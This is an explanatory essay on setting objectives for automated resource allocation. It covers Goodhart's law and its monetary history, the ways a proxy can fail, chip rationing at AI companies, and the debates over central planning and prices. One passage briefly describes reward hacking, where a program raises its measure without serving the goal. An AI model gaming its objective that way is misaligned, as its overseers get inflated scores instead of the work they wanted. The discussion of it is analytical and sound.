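# Setting goals for automated resource allocation, and how targets distort behaviour

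## What an automated allocator is asked to do

Resource allocation means dividing a limited supply among competing uses. A hospital divides operating-theatre hours among surgical teams, a planning ministry divides steel among factories, and a technology company divides computer chips among its research groups and products. For most of history people did this by judgment, bargaining, or trade. Automated allocation hands some or all of the decision to a rule or a program, which may be a formula in a spreadsheet or a scheduler that reassigns thousands of chips every few minutes. A manager can decide case by case without stating a purpose, but before a program can decide anything, someone has to write the purpose down in a form that yields a number.

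That written purpose is the objective function, a formula that gives each possible allocation a score, which the allocator tries to maximize. The allocator also works under constraints, which are limits every allocation must respect, such as the number of chips available. If n teams receive x₁, x₂, …, xₙ chips and the company owns 100, the allocator looks for the values that maximize the score U(x₁, …, xₙ) while keeping x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ at or below 100. Computers are good at this kind of search, even when it is laborious, but the owner still has to choose U.

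What the owner wants is usually hard to measure. A research laboratory wants discoveries, which may take years or never come, and a hospital wants its patients to be healthier than they would otherwise have been. So U generally contains a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the owner wants, such as papers for discoveries or completed operations for health. A proxy becomes a target when somebody sets a level of it that a person, team or program must reach, and judges them by it. A hospital can record its waiting times for years just for information, but once somebody's budget depends on them, the people who record them have a reason to care what the figures are.

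The owner of a scarce resource can steer its use by assigning quantities, setting prices or scoring outcomes. When the centre assigns quantities, it might give 40 chips to one team and 25 to another. To do this well, it has to know what each team would do with its chips. A price is what a user gives up for one more unit, in real money or in artificial money that the organisation issues. Suppose three teams together ask for 150 chips when an hour on a chip costs one credit, and for 100 when it costs two. If the company has 100 chips, the clearing price is two credits, and the centre doesn't need to find out which 50 chips' worth of work the teams could do without. Someone still has to decide how many credits each team starts with. Under scoring, the centre lets the teams choose their methods and judges the results, for instance by basing next quarter's share on the training runs finished this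 quarter. Organisations mix these approaches freely. A company may assign the research division a fixed total, let teams bid for shares of it, and score the head of the division on results.

### One hundred chips

A small example shows how much the choice of U matters. A company owns a cluster of 100 chips and scores it on occupancy, the share of chips assigned to any job, useful or not. Some jobs are filler, such as a forgotten session that holds a chip overnight or a test that someone reruns for no reason. Here are four ways to run the cluster.

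| Useful chips | Filler chips | Idle chips | Occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% |

A program that maximises occupancy scores the top three rows equally, although they contain 100, 60 and 0 chips of useful work. Its choice among them will depend on incidental details of the software, such as which jobs are easiest to pack together. A worse fault is that it ranks the bottom row last, below even the row with no useful work. The bottom row contains exactly as much useful work as the row with 60 useful chips and 40 of filler, uses less electricity, and leaves 40 chips free for the next user.

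Occupancy is a reasonable target to pick. According to *Even Nvidia’s own research teams can’t get enough GPUs* (Goldman, 2026), AI chips cost over $30,000 each, so an idle one is visible waste. Occupancy is also easy to measure, and it equals the share of useful work exactly as long as every job in the cluster is useful. But while a chip must be occupied to do useful work, it can also be occupied by filler, which raises the score just as much. Forbidding filler does not help much by itself, because someone must then define filler, which brings back the original problem of specifying what counts as useful work.

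### Goodhart's law

The general form of this problem is called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England from 1968 to 1985. In the early 1970s central banks began to target the money supply, which they had some hope of controlling, in order to keep inflation low. Each country tended to choose the measure of money whose relationship with national income in cash terms had been most stable. Goodhart recalled in his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018) that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975. The oil shock and other upheavals of 1973–74 explained some of this, but he was struck that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets.

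The British example was broad money, known as M3, which includes most kinds of bank deposit. A 1974 Bank of England study, *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, compared actual money holdings with forecasts from statistical equations. Narrow money mostly matched the forecasts, but total M3 had grown persistently faster than forecast. The study attributed this to a change in the banks' own behaviour, caused by the new arrangements for bank competition and credit introduced in 1971.

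Goodhart presented what became Goodhart's law at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, in its bibliography of the conference volumes, identifies his paper as the first reference to the law. His wording, reprinted in his *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), was that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law*, he called this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The version that most people quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later. McIntyre (2000) credits it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about audits of British universities and followed earlier work by Keith Hoskin.

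Goodhart's own explanation has two parts, though people tend to remember only one. The first is that the people being controlled change their behaviour because they now have an incentive to meet the target. This is close to the Lucas critique, the argument in economics that a relationship observed under one policy will not hold under another because people adapt. The second is that the authorities, having announced a target, want to show that they have met it, so they may change their own conduct or ignore manipulation they notice.

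The Conservative government that took office in Britain in 1979 centred its financial strategy on a target for M3, a measure of the money supply, despite warnings from the Bank of England and from Goodhart in particular, as Goodhart (1997) recounts in *Whither Now?*. A direct control on bank growth, known as the corset, was still in force, and banks had been avoiding it by routing business through channels that M3 did not count. When the government lifted the corset in the summer of 1980, that business returned to the banks' books. Bank of England staff had forecast a rise in M3 of somewhat over 2% for June, but the rise was nearly 5%. M3 kept growing fast in the following years, yet incomes in cash terms did not surge with it. The government missed its target badly, but inflation still fell at about the rate it had wanted. A program instructed to hit the M3 target would have raised interest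 rates further in the middle of a recession.

A number can be informative and still be a bad thing to maximise. In the 1970s Goodhart opposed rigid rules based on a money target but saw the benefit of using a forecast of money growth as a guide. Three decades later, in *Whatever became of the Monetary Aggregates?*, Goodhart (2007) complained that British governments had gone from treating control of money as essential to paying it little or no attention, and argued that policymakers should still cross-check their decisions against it.

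### Four ways for a proxy to come loose

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind the law, which its short form leaves out. In the paper's framework, a regulator, meaning anyone who steers a system, has a true goal G that assigns a value to every possible state of the world. The regulator does not know enough to act on G and so acts on a proxy M, for example by accepting only states in which M reaches some threshold c. A Goodhart effect occurs when this optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between M and G. Several of the mechanisms can operate at once. The paper classifies them using simple models and contains no data, so it does not show how often each one occurs.

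In the regressional variant the proxy is the goal plus random error, M = G + noise. Suppose a company receives 200 research proposals, has experts forecast the value of each, and gives chips to the ten with the highest forecasts. Those ten are probably better than average, but their forecasts are also too high on average, since an upward error helps a proposal into the top ten. If true values and errors are independent and follow bell curves with variances σ_G² and σ², and the errors average zero, a proposal whose forecast is d points above the average has an expected true value only d × σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ²) points above it. With equal variances, a proposal forecast to be 20 points above average has an expected true value 10 points above average. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the effects because it occurs with every inexact measure. In this simple model it is also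 mild, since the company still does better by choosing the top ten than by drawing lots, although the chosen proposals turn out less valuable on average than forecast.

Extremal failures come from pushing a proxy outside the range in which anyone observed it. Suppose a year of logs shows a cluster's occupancy moving between 50% and 75%, with more finished work at every step up. The owner concludes that 99% must be better. The logs are accurate, but they contain no data above 75%. At 99% there are almost no spare chips, so a job has nowhere to move when its hardware fails, a job that needs 30 chips at once waits behind a long line of small ones, and the cluster finishes less work. Sometimes the owner has fitted too simple a curve to the data, and sometimes a different process takes over past a certain point, so that the goal G equals the proxy M + x below a boundary and M + y above it.

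A proxy can also fail because the owner's intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal, which is the causal variant. Suppose a company notices that its most valuable projects have used the most chips, and doubles the chips of every weak project in the hope of similar results. The extra chips help a little, but most of the past correlation arose because promising ideas led to both good results and generous allocations. After the change, chip use is high everywhere and is a much weaker sign of which projects are good. This company misread its data, but Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the same thing can happen to an owner who understands the system perfectly. In their example, an owner uses a correct model of wind speed to build windmills, and the wind changes once there are enough of them.

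The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own goals. Suppose a company announces that any team whose occupancy falls below 90% will lose chips. One team has 50 chips but useful work for only 30, so its occupancy is 60%. It runs filler on 15 more, reaches 90%, and keeps all its chips. A neighbouring team keeps 85% of its chips busy with real work and doesn't pad the figure, so the company takes chips from the team that was using them better. Manheim and Garrabrant call incentives that backfire like this cobra effects, after a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones. They also allow for cases without any reward, in which an agent learns what the regulator selects for and positions itself to benefit.

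Britain's M3 seems to have become unreliable in at least two of these ways. The authorities' reforms of 1971 changed the behaviour that the equations described, which looks like a causal failure. The banks also found ways around the corset, which was an adversarial one.

### A wrong measure and a gamed one

People often confuse two complaints about targets that call for different repairs. The first is that the measure is wrong, even though nobody is gaming it. If a scheduler fills a cluster with 60 useful jobs and 40 filler jobs because its formula gives both the same credit, neither the scheduler nor the jobs' owners have deceived anyone. The second is that the measure was a fair guide until somebody's interests came to depend on it. In a cluster where everyone runs only useful jobs, occupancy is an excellent proxy for useful work until the company threatens to take chips from teams that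 score low.

Manheim and Garrabrant's categories can be sorted by this distinction. Regressional, extremal and causal failures can occur with the regulator alone, while adversarial failures require another actor. A practical test is to ask how the allocation would turn out if the people affected had no stake in the number. If it would still be bad, the formula needs changing, and inspectors will find nobody to punish. If it would be good, a more sophisticated formula may only lead people to look for another gap to exploit, and the owner should look at what the score decides and who checks it.

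A gamed measure is also a slightly wrong one, because gaming always exploits some difference between the measure and the goal. The line between the two blurs further with programs, since one that searches hard enough can find ways to raise the measure without serving the goal, even though it has no motive. Machine-learning researchers call this reward hacking. It is still worth asking whether a measure is being gamed, because nearly every measure in use is imperfect and only some are being gamed.

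### How AI companies ration chips now

OpenAI and Google, two leading AI developers, appear to divide their own chips largely by managers' decision. Goldman quotes Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, describing the allocation of its GPUs, the processors that train and run AI models, as "pain and suffering". *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits". These work as grants that an executive approves or refuses. People close to the company said that researchers who did not work on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, were often refused or given too little to test their idea. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who wanted to work on models that keep learning without forgetting what they know, left in January 2026 after being repeatedly refused more resources,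 according to The American Bazaar, citing the Financial Times.

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, denied that the company had turned away from long-term work. In a reply printed by The Irish Times, he said that foundational research accounts for most of the company's computing and includes hundreds of projects that began from the bottom up. Both accounts can be true, because research can receive most of the computing while some kinds of research receive little. Brockman described the bet behind the priorities in an interview with Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He considers it settled that text models will lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. An executive who believes that can turn down a good proposal for work on video and think the decision is correct.

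Google's internal arrangement looks similar. Its search business, its cloud customers and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, all want the company's own AI chips, called TPUs, according to a May 2026 Bloomberg report that The Star ran as *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing*. Andrew Dai, then a researcher at DeepMind, found that Gemini, Google's main AI model, could not tell from photographs who was winning a board game. He concluded that he would not get the computing power to work on the problem at Google, and left to found a company. He says that in 2024 Google paused some research projects for about three months because of one large training run, and that some people abandoned their work. Google Brain, which Google merged with DeepMind in 2023, had once let researchers spend credits in an internal market with changing prices.

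Many of these accounts come from people who left, several of whom now run start-ups and have a reason to praise working elsewhere. None of them can show that the projects Google or OpenAI turned down were worth more than the ones that went ahead. Their reports of how colleagues behave are more telling, because the behaviour resembles gaming even though there is no formula to game. People optimise for visible relevance to the flagship product, as they would for any other proxy. Dai said researchers who want more chips now often favour short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini, since leadership finds those easier to support. Bryan Catanzaro told Goldman that his own research teams at Nvidia, which designs the GPUs, are short of them too. He said his project gained support as people inside the company came to understand its importance, and that "better storytelling"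 was part of the change.

Google's public description of its method is not precise enough for a program to follow. The company told Bloomberg that it balances the needs of today's customers and users against long-term investment in research, but this description doesn't include the relative weight of the two goals. An objective function needs that weight. In U = w × (value to customers) + (1 − w) × (value of research), someone has to set w and find a way to put a number on research that has not happened yet. Managers set w implicitly every time they choose, and may set it differently the next week. They also use chips for purposes that neither term covers, such as keeping staff. The Star reports that Google offered Anna Goldie more computing power to stay when she was about to leave DeepMind to start a company.

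There are four main positions on what to do about this. The first is to write down a single objective for the whole organisation, including the weights, and compute the best allocation from it. Its supporters argue that managers make the same trade-offs anyway and hide them. Advocates of prices argue that the people who would use a chip know what it is worth, so the centre should hand out budgets and let a clearing price decide who gets it. A third group would keep targets but choose them with gaming in mind, combine several measures and fund inspections. The most cautious position is that any objective will be wrong in some cases, so the owner should limit how hard people or programs pursue it.

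## The case for one stated objective, computed centrally

In 1938 the laboratory of the Soviet Plywood Trust asked Leonid Kantorovich, a mathematician at Leningrad State University, how to divide work among its eight peeling machines. Each machine could peel all five kinds of wood, but at different speeds. The plan fixed the five woods' shares of output at 10%, 12%, 28%, 36% and 14%, and the trust wanted as much output as possible in that mix. Kantorovich called this starting point "rather accidental" in the autobiography he wrote for the Nobel Prize, *Leonid Vitaliyevich Kantorovich*. The problem led him to the idea behind central computation, which is that once a planner has stated an objective and listed the limits, the best allocation can be calculated.

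Kantorovich (1939), in *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production*, showed that the trust could get about 5% more out of its eight machines by specialising them than by simply having each one peel all five woods in the required proportions. The sixth machine, for example, was faster than two of the others on the fourth wood but the slowest of all on every other wood, so his solution kept it on the fourth wood all day. Three other machines also worked on a single wood, and the remaining four each divided the day between two. The gain was small because the machines were so similar. In an invented example with more varied machines, it was 11%.

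The solution was hard to find because the standard methods of the time would have required solving thousands or even millions of systems of equations. Kantorovich's shortcut was to give each wood a number, which he called a resolving multiplier. The planner multiplies a machine's daily output of each wood by that wood's multiplier and assigns the machine to the wood with the largest product, splitting its day if two woods tie. If the resulting plan yields too little of some wood, the planner raises that wood's multiplier and repeats the calculation until the proportions are right. The planner therefore has to find five multipliers instead of forty separate fractions of a working day. Kantorovich wrote that a complicated case might take five or six hours, and that checking a finished solution took 10 to 15 minutes.

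Another of Kantorovich's examples shows why he thought managers needed a stated objective. Three excavators have to move 20,000 cubic metres of each of three kinds of earth. The best division of the work takes 282 hours, and a poor one takes 322. Under both plans every excavator is busy the whole time and works at its standard rate, so he observed that the usual indicators could not reveal the difference.

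Kantorovich also argued for making many decisions together. Soviet design offices chose between brick, concrete and other materials separately for each building, often for trivial reasons, and construction then stalled when a material ran out. He proposed that planners list two or three workable designs for each structure, with the materials and labour each needs, and choose designs for 100 or 200 structures together so that the totals fit the supplies. No single office could do this, because the best design for a school depends on how much cement is needed for bridges.

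### Training runs and serving units

*A Note About Kantorovich's Paper* (Koopmans, 1960) pointed out that all the problems in the 1939 paper are what mathematicians now call linear programming problems. A linear program lists activities, the value of one unit of each, and how much of every scarce resource that unit uses. The planner chooses the amounts y₁, …, yₙ that maximise the total value, v₁y₁ + … + vₙyₙ, without using more of any resource than there is. "Linear" means that doubling an activity doubles both its value and its use of resources.

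Suppose a company divides its hardware between training new AI models and serving existing ones to users. A training run needs two chips and one unit of power, while a serving unit needs one chip and one unit of power. The company has 100 chips and 80 units of power. Management values a training run at 3 and a serving unit at 2. If T is the number of training runs and S the number of serving units, the problem is to maximise 3T + 2S subject to

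- 2T + S ≤ 100 (chips)
- T + S ≤ 80 (power)
- T ≥ 0 and S ≥ 0.

On a graph, the plans that respect these limits fill a four-sided figure. The score rises steadily, falls steadily or stays level along each edge, so one corner always has the highest score. One of the corners is the plan to do nothing. The table shows the other three, with their scores at the original weights and at a higher weight on training.

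| Plan | Chips used | Power used | 3T + 2S | 5T + 2S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0, S = 80 | 80 | 80 | 160 | 160 |
| T = 20, S = 60 | 100 | 80 | 180 | 220 |
| T = 50, S = 0 | 100 | 50 | 150 | 250 |

At the original weights, the best plan is 20 training runs and 60 serving units, which scores 180. No plan can score higher, because the score is 3T + 2S, and adding the chip limit to the power limit gives 3T + 2S ≤ 180.

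The calculation also yields a shadow price for each resource, the gain in the objective from one more unit of it. With 101 chips the best plan becomes T = 21, S = 59, and with 81 units of power it becomes T = 19, S = 62. Both plans score 181, so a chip and a unit of power each have a shadow price of 1. These prices come from the plan, without anyone buying or selling, and they make small decisions easier. A new experiment that needs three chips and one unit of power would displace work worth 4, so the company should run it only if it is worth more than 4. Kantorovich's multipliers worked in the same way. He suggested that two factories compare the ratio of their multipliers for the same two parts. If the ratios differed, the factories could make more of both parts by exchanging some of their work.

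The best plan depends on the weights management chooses. If management raises the value of a training run from 3 to 5, the best plan on the same hardware is 50 training runs and no serving. The shadow price of a chip rises to 2.5, and that of power falls to zero because 30 units are now unused. The computation cannot determine which weight is right.

The plan also doesn't change smoothly with the weights. With serving units valued at 2, the mixed plan is best for any weight on training between 2 and 4, so managers who disagree about whether a run is worth 2.5 or 3.5 would still get the same plan. But if the weight rises from 3.9 to 4.1, the company stops serving its users. A sensible owner would conclude that the formula lacks something, such as a minimum level of service or a falling value for each additional run, and add it. Supporters of a single objective see this as an advantage of writing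 it down, since an absurd plan exposes a fault in the formula that a manager might never have noticed in their own judgment.

### Planning a whole economy

Kantorovich soon applied the method beyond the factory. He wrote *The Best Use of Economic Resources* in 1942, but it came out only seventeen years later, according to Katsenelinboigen's *Mathematical Economics in the Soviet Union*. Meanwhile, Soviet planners balanced the supply and use of materials by hand, which took months of back and forth. Economists including Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek had long argued that planners could not do without markets, partly because planning required so much calculation.

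In his 1990 paper *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, the computer scientist Paul Cockshott argued that calling an economy too complex to plan relies on premises about computation, which people outside economics can check. He presented an algorithm for constructing a balanced plan in time proportional to N log N, where N measures the complexity of the economy. By that estimate, doubling the complexity only slightly more than doubles the computing time. He and the economist Allin Cottrell made the broader case in their 1993 book *Towards a New Socialism*, in which computers calculate what to produce and replace the market wholly or in part.

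A balanced plan has to cover both the goods people finally want and everything used to make them. Bread needs flour, flour needs milling machines, and the machines need steel, which itself needs machines. If d lists the final goods people are to receive and the table A records what each product requires, the total output x must satisfy x = Ax + d. A computer can start from a guess at x, check which products come out short or in surplus, correct the guess, and repeat. If the table is reasonably well behaved, each round shrinks the remaining error by at least a constant factor. The table is also sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero, because each product uses few others directly. With 12 million products, a full table has 144 trillion entries. If each product uses 100 others directly, only 1.2 billion of these are above zero, and the computer can skip the rest.

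Samothrakis (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and modern planned economies*, updates the argument with ideas from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns which actions bring it reward over time. He points out that its equation for the long-run value of a situation has the same form as x = Ax + d. He thinks computation is no longer the obstacle, because modern solvers can find approximate answers for trillions of states when the data contain regularities. For example, demand for different shoe sizes largely follows from the ages of the population, so a planner needn't estimate each size from scratch. His evidence is a paper on deep learning and tree search, which doesn't show that anyone has computed a plan for a national economy this way.

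Samothrakis also acknowledges that such a plan would leave out products nobody had yet thought of. Solving x = Ax + d with the products of 2023 would, after years of effort, give a perfect 2023 economy in 2030. He therefore wants planners to work alongside the market and concentrate on basic goods, tools and components that people can use for many purposes.

### The cost of computation

The statistician Cosma Shalizi admires Kantorovich and has little affection for markets, but his *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) is the best-known reply to these hopes. He starts from the best guarantee available for solving linear programs, in which the number of arithmetic steps grows in proportion to (m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/h) for n variables, m constraints and a permitted error of h. If the constraints grow along with the variables, the number of steps grows roughly as n^3.5.

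In 2012, a commercial solver on a desktop computer could handle 12 or 13 million variables in a few minutes, about as many as the estimated 12 million distinct products in the Soviet Union in 1983. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat the same coat in two cities as two different goods. With a thousand locations, 12 million variables become 12 billion. Shalizi took solving time to grow as the 3.5 power of the number of variables, so if the original problem took one second, the larger one would take about 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years. He had generously assumed one second instead of a few minutes, which he equated with waiting about a decade for faster machines, so the years since 2012 do not by themselves refute him.

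A reader commented under the essay that a supercomputer of the day was some fifty thousand times faster than a desktop and would finish in about a week. Shalizi replied in a follow-up, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), that a supercomputer is fast mainly because it works on many parts of a problem at once, which helps only if those parts are largely independent. An economy doesn't split easily, if only because every industry draws on the same supply of labour. Planners could split it anyway by ignoring some of the connections, but then each part would behave much like a separate firm, and somebody would have to coordinate the parts.

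A planner could also accept a plan that is merely good, but this saves much less time than one would expect, because the permitted error enters the formula for computing time only through a logarithm. Relaxing the error from one part in a million to one part in a thousand halves the time, so a thousand years becomes five hundred. Shalizi suspected that stopping at the first plan to reach an acceptable score would be no easier, since a planner who could do that quickly could keep raising the required score until the plan was nearly the best one. Computing only the shadow prices and letting factories respond to them does not help either, as far as anyone knows, because finding the prices is as hard as finding the plan.

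Shalizi agrees that Cockshott's fast algorithm works, but objects that it solves an easier problem. Planners must already have decided how much of everything to produce and by which method, and the algorithm then adds up the inputs. In the training and serving example, it would be given T = 20 and S = 60 and would calculate that the plan needs 100 chips and 80 units of power. The hard part was choosing 20 and 60. Planners can't avoid the choice by always using the most efficient method, because whether a method that saves steel but uses more electricity is more efficient depends on the relative values of steel and electricity. Shalizi adds that some of Cockshott's later papers do state the full problem, but don't work out how long it would take to solve.

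Shalizi seems right about the algorithm. His estimate of a thousand years is less certain, because the formula gives an upper limit on the computing time for any linear program of that size, and real economies may have some structure that makes their plans easier to compute. He acknowledges this possibility but sees no reason to expect it. Nobody in the exchange had tried to compute a plan on anything like this scale, so the burden of proof is on those who say it is feasible.

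### All-or-nothing projects

Linear programs assume that an activity can run at any level. If plan A and plan B are both possible, so is a plan that does half of each. Mathematicians call a set of plans with this property convex, and the fast solvers depend on it. Production plans often lack this property because of fixed costs. Shalizi's example is a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk, which needs a crew, fuel and a runway however few people are on board, and half a flight carries nobody. No general-purpose method can find the best plan quickly once such activities are included.

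A change to the training example shows what goes wrong. Suppose the training runs form one experiment that yields nothing unless the company does at least 30 of them. The training in the old best plan, with T = 20, now scores nothing. The company should do the experiment, because 30 runs and 40 serving units score 170, while 80 serving units without training score 160. But at T = 30 and S = 40, ten units of power are left over and another chip would allow one more serving unit, so the shadow price of a chip is 2 and that of power is 0. A training run uses two chips, which are worth 4 at those prices, and scores only 3. Every run therefore looks like a waste, but cancelling the experiment would lower the company's score by 10.

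With one such project, a program can compare the best plan that includes it with the best plan that doesn't. With 40 projects there are about a trillion combinations. Clever methods can rule out many of them, but not always enough. Samothrakis describes a related difficulty for planners. A factory's use of materials often doesn't rise in proportion to its output, and a machine may not run at all at low volumes, so each factory would have to report a whole function instead of the few numbers needed for a linear plan. He has worked on methods for handling this and says that they require more computing. Shalizi notes that fixed costs also undermine the theorems that markets reach the best outcome, so this objection doesn't automatically favour prices.

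### Where the weights come from

Even a computer of unlimited speed would need an objective, and Kantorovich largely took his as given. In the plywood problem, the state had already fixed the proportions of the five woods. For a factory that made two products with no fixed mix, he proposed maximising az + by, where z and y are the quantities and a and b are their values in roubles. Somebody still had to set those values. Shalizi argues that fixing proportions doesn't avoid the difficulty, since a planner who demands three nappies for every towel has already made a judgment about their relative value. A private firm can compare the two by what they sell for, but the planners of a whole economy can't rely on profit because they set the prices that determine it.

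Planners have usually answered that the public should choose. Shalizi doubts that it can, because a plan for millions of goods in thousands of places is too complicated for anyone to have an opinion about. If citizens voted on a summary instead, such as more children's clothing and less furniture, someone would still have to decide between coats and shoes, and between one town and another, and those decisions involve values as much as the vote does. A dictator couldn't hold real preferences over millions of goods either. Shalizi says he has no proof that the problem is insoluble.

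Samothrakis tries to make the people who fill in the details more accountable. He proposes a planning institution with no permanent staff. People would serve for five to seven years on loan from other work, alongside many citizens chosen by lot. One branch would do the calculations. Another would look after fairness, use votes, consumption habits and online discussion to find out what different groups believe, and have the power to veto products. A third would keep inventing new ways to measure whether people were satisfied, because an institution that sets its own targets can set them where it can't fail. These arrangements might prevent a small group from capturing the plan, but they don't supply the weights. Samothrakis says it is unclear what planners would use to measure demand, and asks how anyone would decide whether a pair of jeans is worth more than 100 eggs.

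A more original part of his proposal tries to make the choice of weights matter less. It uses a measure that reinforcement learning researchers call power, which is the best long-run score an agent could reach from a given position, averaged over many possible reward functions. A position with high power is useful whatever the agent later turns out to want. In an economy, this favours goods with many uses, such as water or tools, over goods with one, such as a ready-made meal. A company that can't decide whether a training run is worth 3 or 5 might prefer general-purpose chips to chips that can only serve users. The approach is limited because people eventually want specific goods such as meals, and because someone must still say how likely each possible goal is.

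Despite their different positions, Shalizi and Samothrakis both think that a plan must change in response to what users do with its products. Shalizi knows of no mechanism for this as rich and easy to use as a market, but he adds that markets give more weight to the wishes of the rich than to the needs of the poor. A supporter of planning can fairly say that people can at least dispute public weights, however crude they are.

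### The same method inside one company

Much of this criticism weakens when the planner is a single company. In his follow-up, Shalizi says that Kantorovich's kind of planning is entirely possible when planners have good data, a clear objective and a problem of limited scope, and that the permissible scope grows with computing power. A company that schedules 500 projects on ten types of hardware for each week of a year has 260,000 variables, far fewer than the 12 million that a desktop could handle in minutes in 2012. Computing time is therefore no reason for such a company to avoid a linear program.

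Some projects are still all-or-nothing. A large training run may need thousands of chips at once, and half that number may be useless to it. But a company with ten such projects has only 1,024 combinations to consider when choosing which to run, and a program can solve the remaining allocation problem for each one. The problem becomes difficult again if the company has hundreds of indivisible jobs that could each start at many different times.

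Unlike the planner of a democratic country, the owner of a company also has the authority to set the weights, but still has to choose the numbers. Profit is a usable guide for a firm that sells towels and nappies, but it is much less help to Google and OpenAI in choosing between current customers and long-term research. In the example, with serving worth 2, the plan changes when the weight on training passes 4, so the owner has to decide whether one more training run is worth more than two serving units. Executives can argue about that, and can give every team the same answer until they change their minds. If the answer is wrong, the program will apply the same error across the whole company.

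A central computation also depends on its data. When critics told Kantorovich that factories often had only rough figures, he replied that someone who picks the larger of two eggs may get a rotten one, but someone who picks the 500 largest out of 1,000 can be fairly confident in the result. Random errors tend to average out over many decisions, but deliberate ones don't, and Shalizi sees "no good mathematical way" of dealing with people who lie to planners about what they have and what they can do. A company's program also depends on honest reporting, because its teams supply the figures for how many chips a run needs and what it is likely to achieve.

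Samothrakis's worry about the perfect economy of 2023 applies especially to a research laboratory. A linear program chooses among activities that someone has already listed, so it cannot choose an idea that nobody has proposed. The owner can reserve some chips for unplanned work, but cannot use the listed projects to calculate how many.

Critics objected that real situations have too many details for mathematics to capture. Kantorovich answered that a planner can find the best plan first and then adjust it for whatever the formula left out, because the method also shows which other plans come close. If the owner of the 100 chips has an unstated reason to want 25 training runs instead of 20, the company can choose a plan with 25 runs and 50 serving units. The score falls from 180 to 175, and the owner can decide whether the reason is worth 5 points.

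## The case for prices

A planner who uses Kantorovich's method gets shadow prices as a by-product, once someone has supplied the objective and the data. Defenders of markets argue that people have to trade at real prices first, because otherwise no planner could gather the data or compare the plans. This argument, which economists call the socialist calculation debate, began in 1920, nineteen years before Kantorovich's paper.

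### Comparing a railway with a canal

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises opened the debate with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). According to Wikipedia's article on the essay, it grew out of a 1919 lecture replying to Otto Neurath, who had argued in a book that central planning was feasible. Mises's argument concerns capital goods, meaning the machines, buildings and materials people use to make other things. If the state owns all of them, they only move between its departments. Nobody buys or sells them, so they have no prices.

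Suppose a ministry can bring coal to a city by railway or by canal. The railway takes 9,000 tonnes of steel and 2 million hours of labour, and the canal takes 1,000 tonnes and 5 million hours. Neither plan uses less of both, so the ministry can't rank them until it knows how many hours of labour a tonne of steel is worth. If labour costs one rouble an hour and steel 500 roubles a tonne, the canal is cheaper, at 5.5 million roubles against 6.5 million. If steel costs 300 roubles, the railway is cheaper, at 4.7 million against 5.3 million.

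Mises was right that planners need a common unit, but a planner with a stated objective and accurate figures for every factory could use Kantorovich's multipliers instead of market prices. Where a planner would get such figures for a whole economy remains an open question.

### Prices by trial and error

The Polish socialist economist Oskar Lange accepted that planners need prices but denied that this requires private ownership. Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone had already shown that a socialist economy's equilibrium, with a clearing price for every good, is the solution to a system of simultaneous equations. Hayek and Lionel Robbins objected that nobody could solve thousands of equations in practice. In *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936), Lange replied that a planning board could find the prices without solving the equations. It could announce any set of prices, raise the price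 of whatever ran short, lower the price of whatever piled up, and repeat. The economist Léon Walras had described markets as groping towards equilibrium in the same way.

Suppose the board applies this procedure to the earlier cluster of 100 chips, where teams ask for 150 at a price of one credit and 100 at two. Demand falls by 50 chips for every extra credit, and the board starts at one credit and adds 0.01 credits for each chip it is short. The price rises from 1 to 1.5, then 1.75, then 1.875, and approaches 2. But if the board adds 0.04 credits per missing chip, the price jumps to 3, where the teams want only 50 chips. The board then cuts the price back to 1, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Lange later acknowledged that he had assumed the process would converge.

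This was a good answer to the complaint about equations, and Lange was confident enough to promise Mises a statue in the halls of the future planning board. It was weaker on managers' incentives. Factory managers had to take the board's prices as given and look for the cheapest way to produce, but a manager who neither keeps the savings nor bears the losses has less reason to look hard.

### Knowledge that never reaches the board

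Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, shifted the question from how to solve the equations to how to get the data they need. He agreed that if one person had all the relevant information, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic. But that information exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" held by separate people.

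Hayek conceded that a committee of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he was concerned with what people know about their own surroundings, such as a machine that stands idle for part of the day, a surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supplies, or a cargo ship about to leave half empty. These facts change constantly, and Hayek thought economic problems arise only because things change. The facts are also lost in statistics, because compiling a total means counting items that differ in place and quality as if they were the same, and those differences may matter a great deal to the decision.

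Later writers often call this knowledge tacit, meaning that people who have it can't fully put it into words. Hayek doesn't use that word in the essay, and some of his examples are easy to put into words. A shipper can say that there is room on tonight's boat, but that fact is useless tomorrow, and nobody at the centre knows to ask about it.

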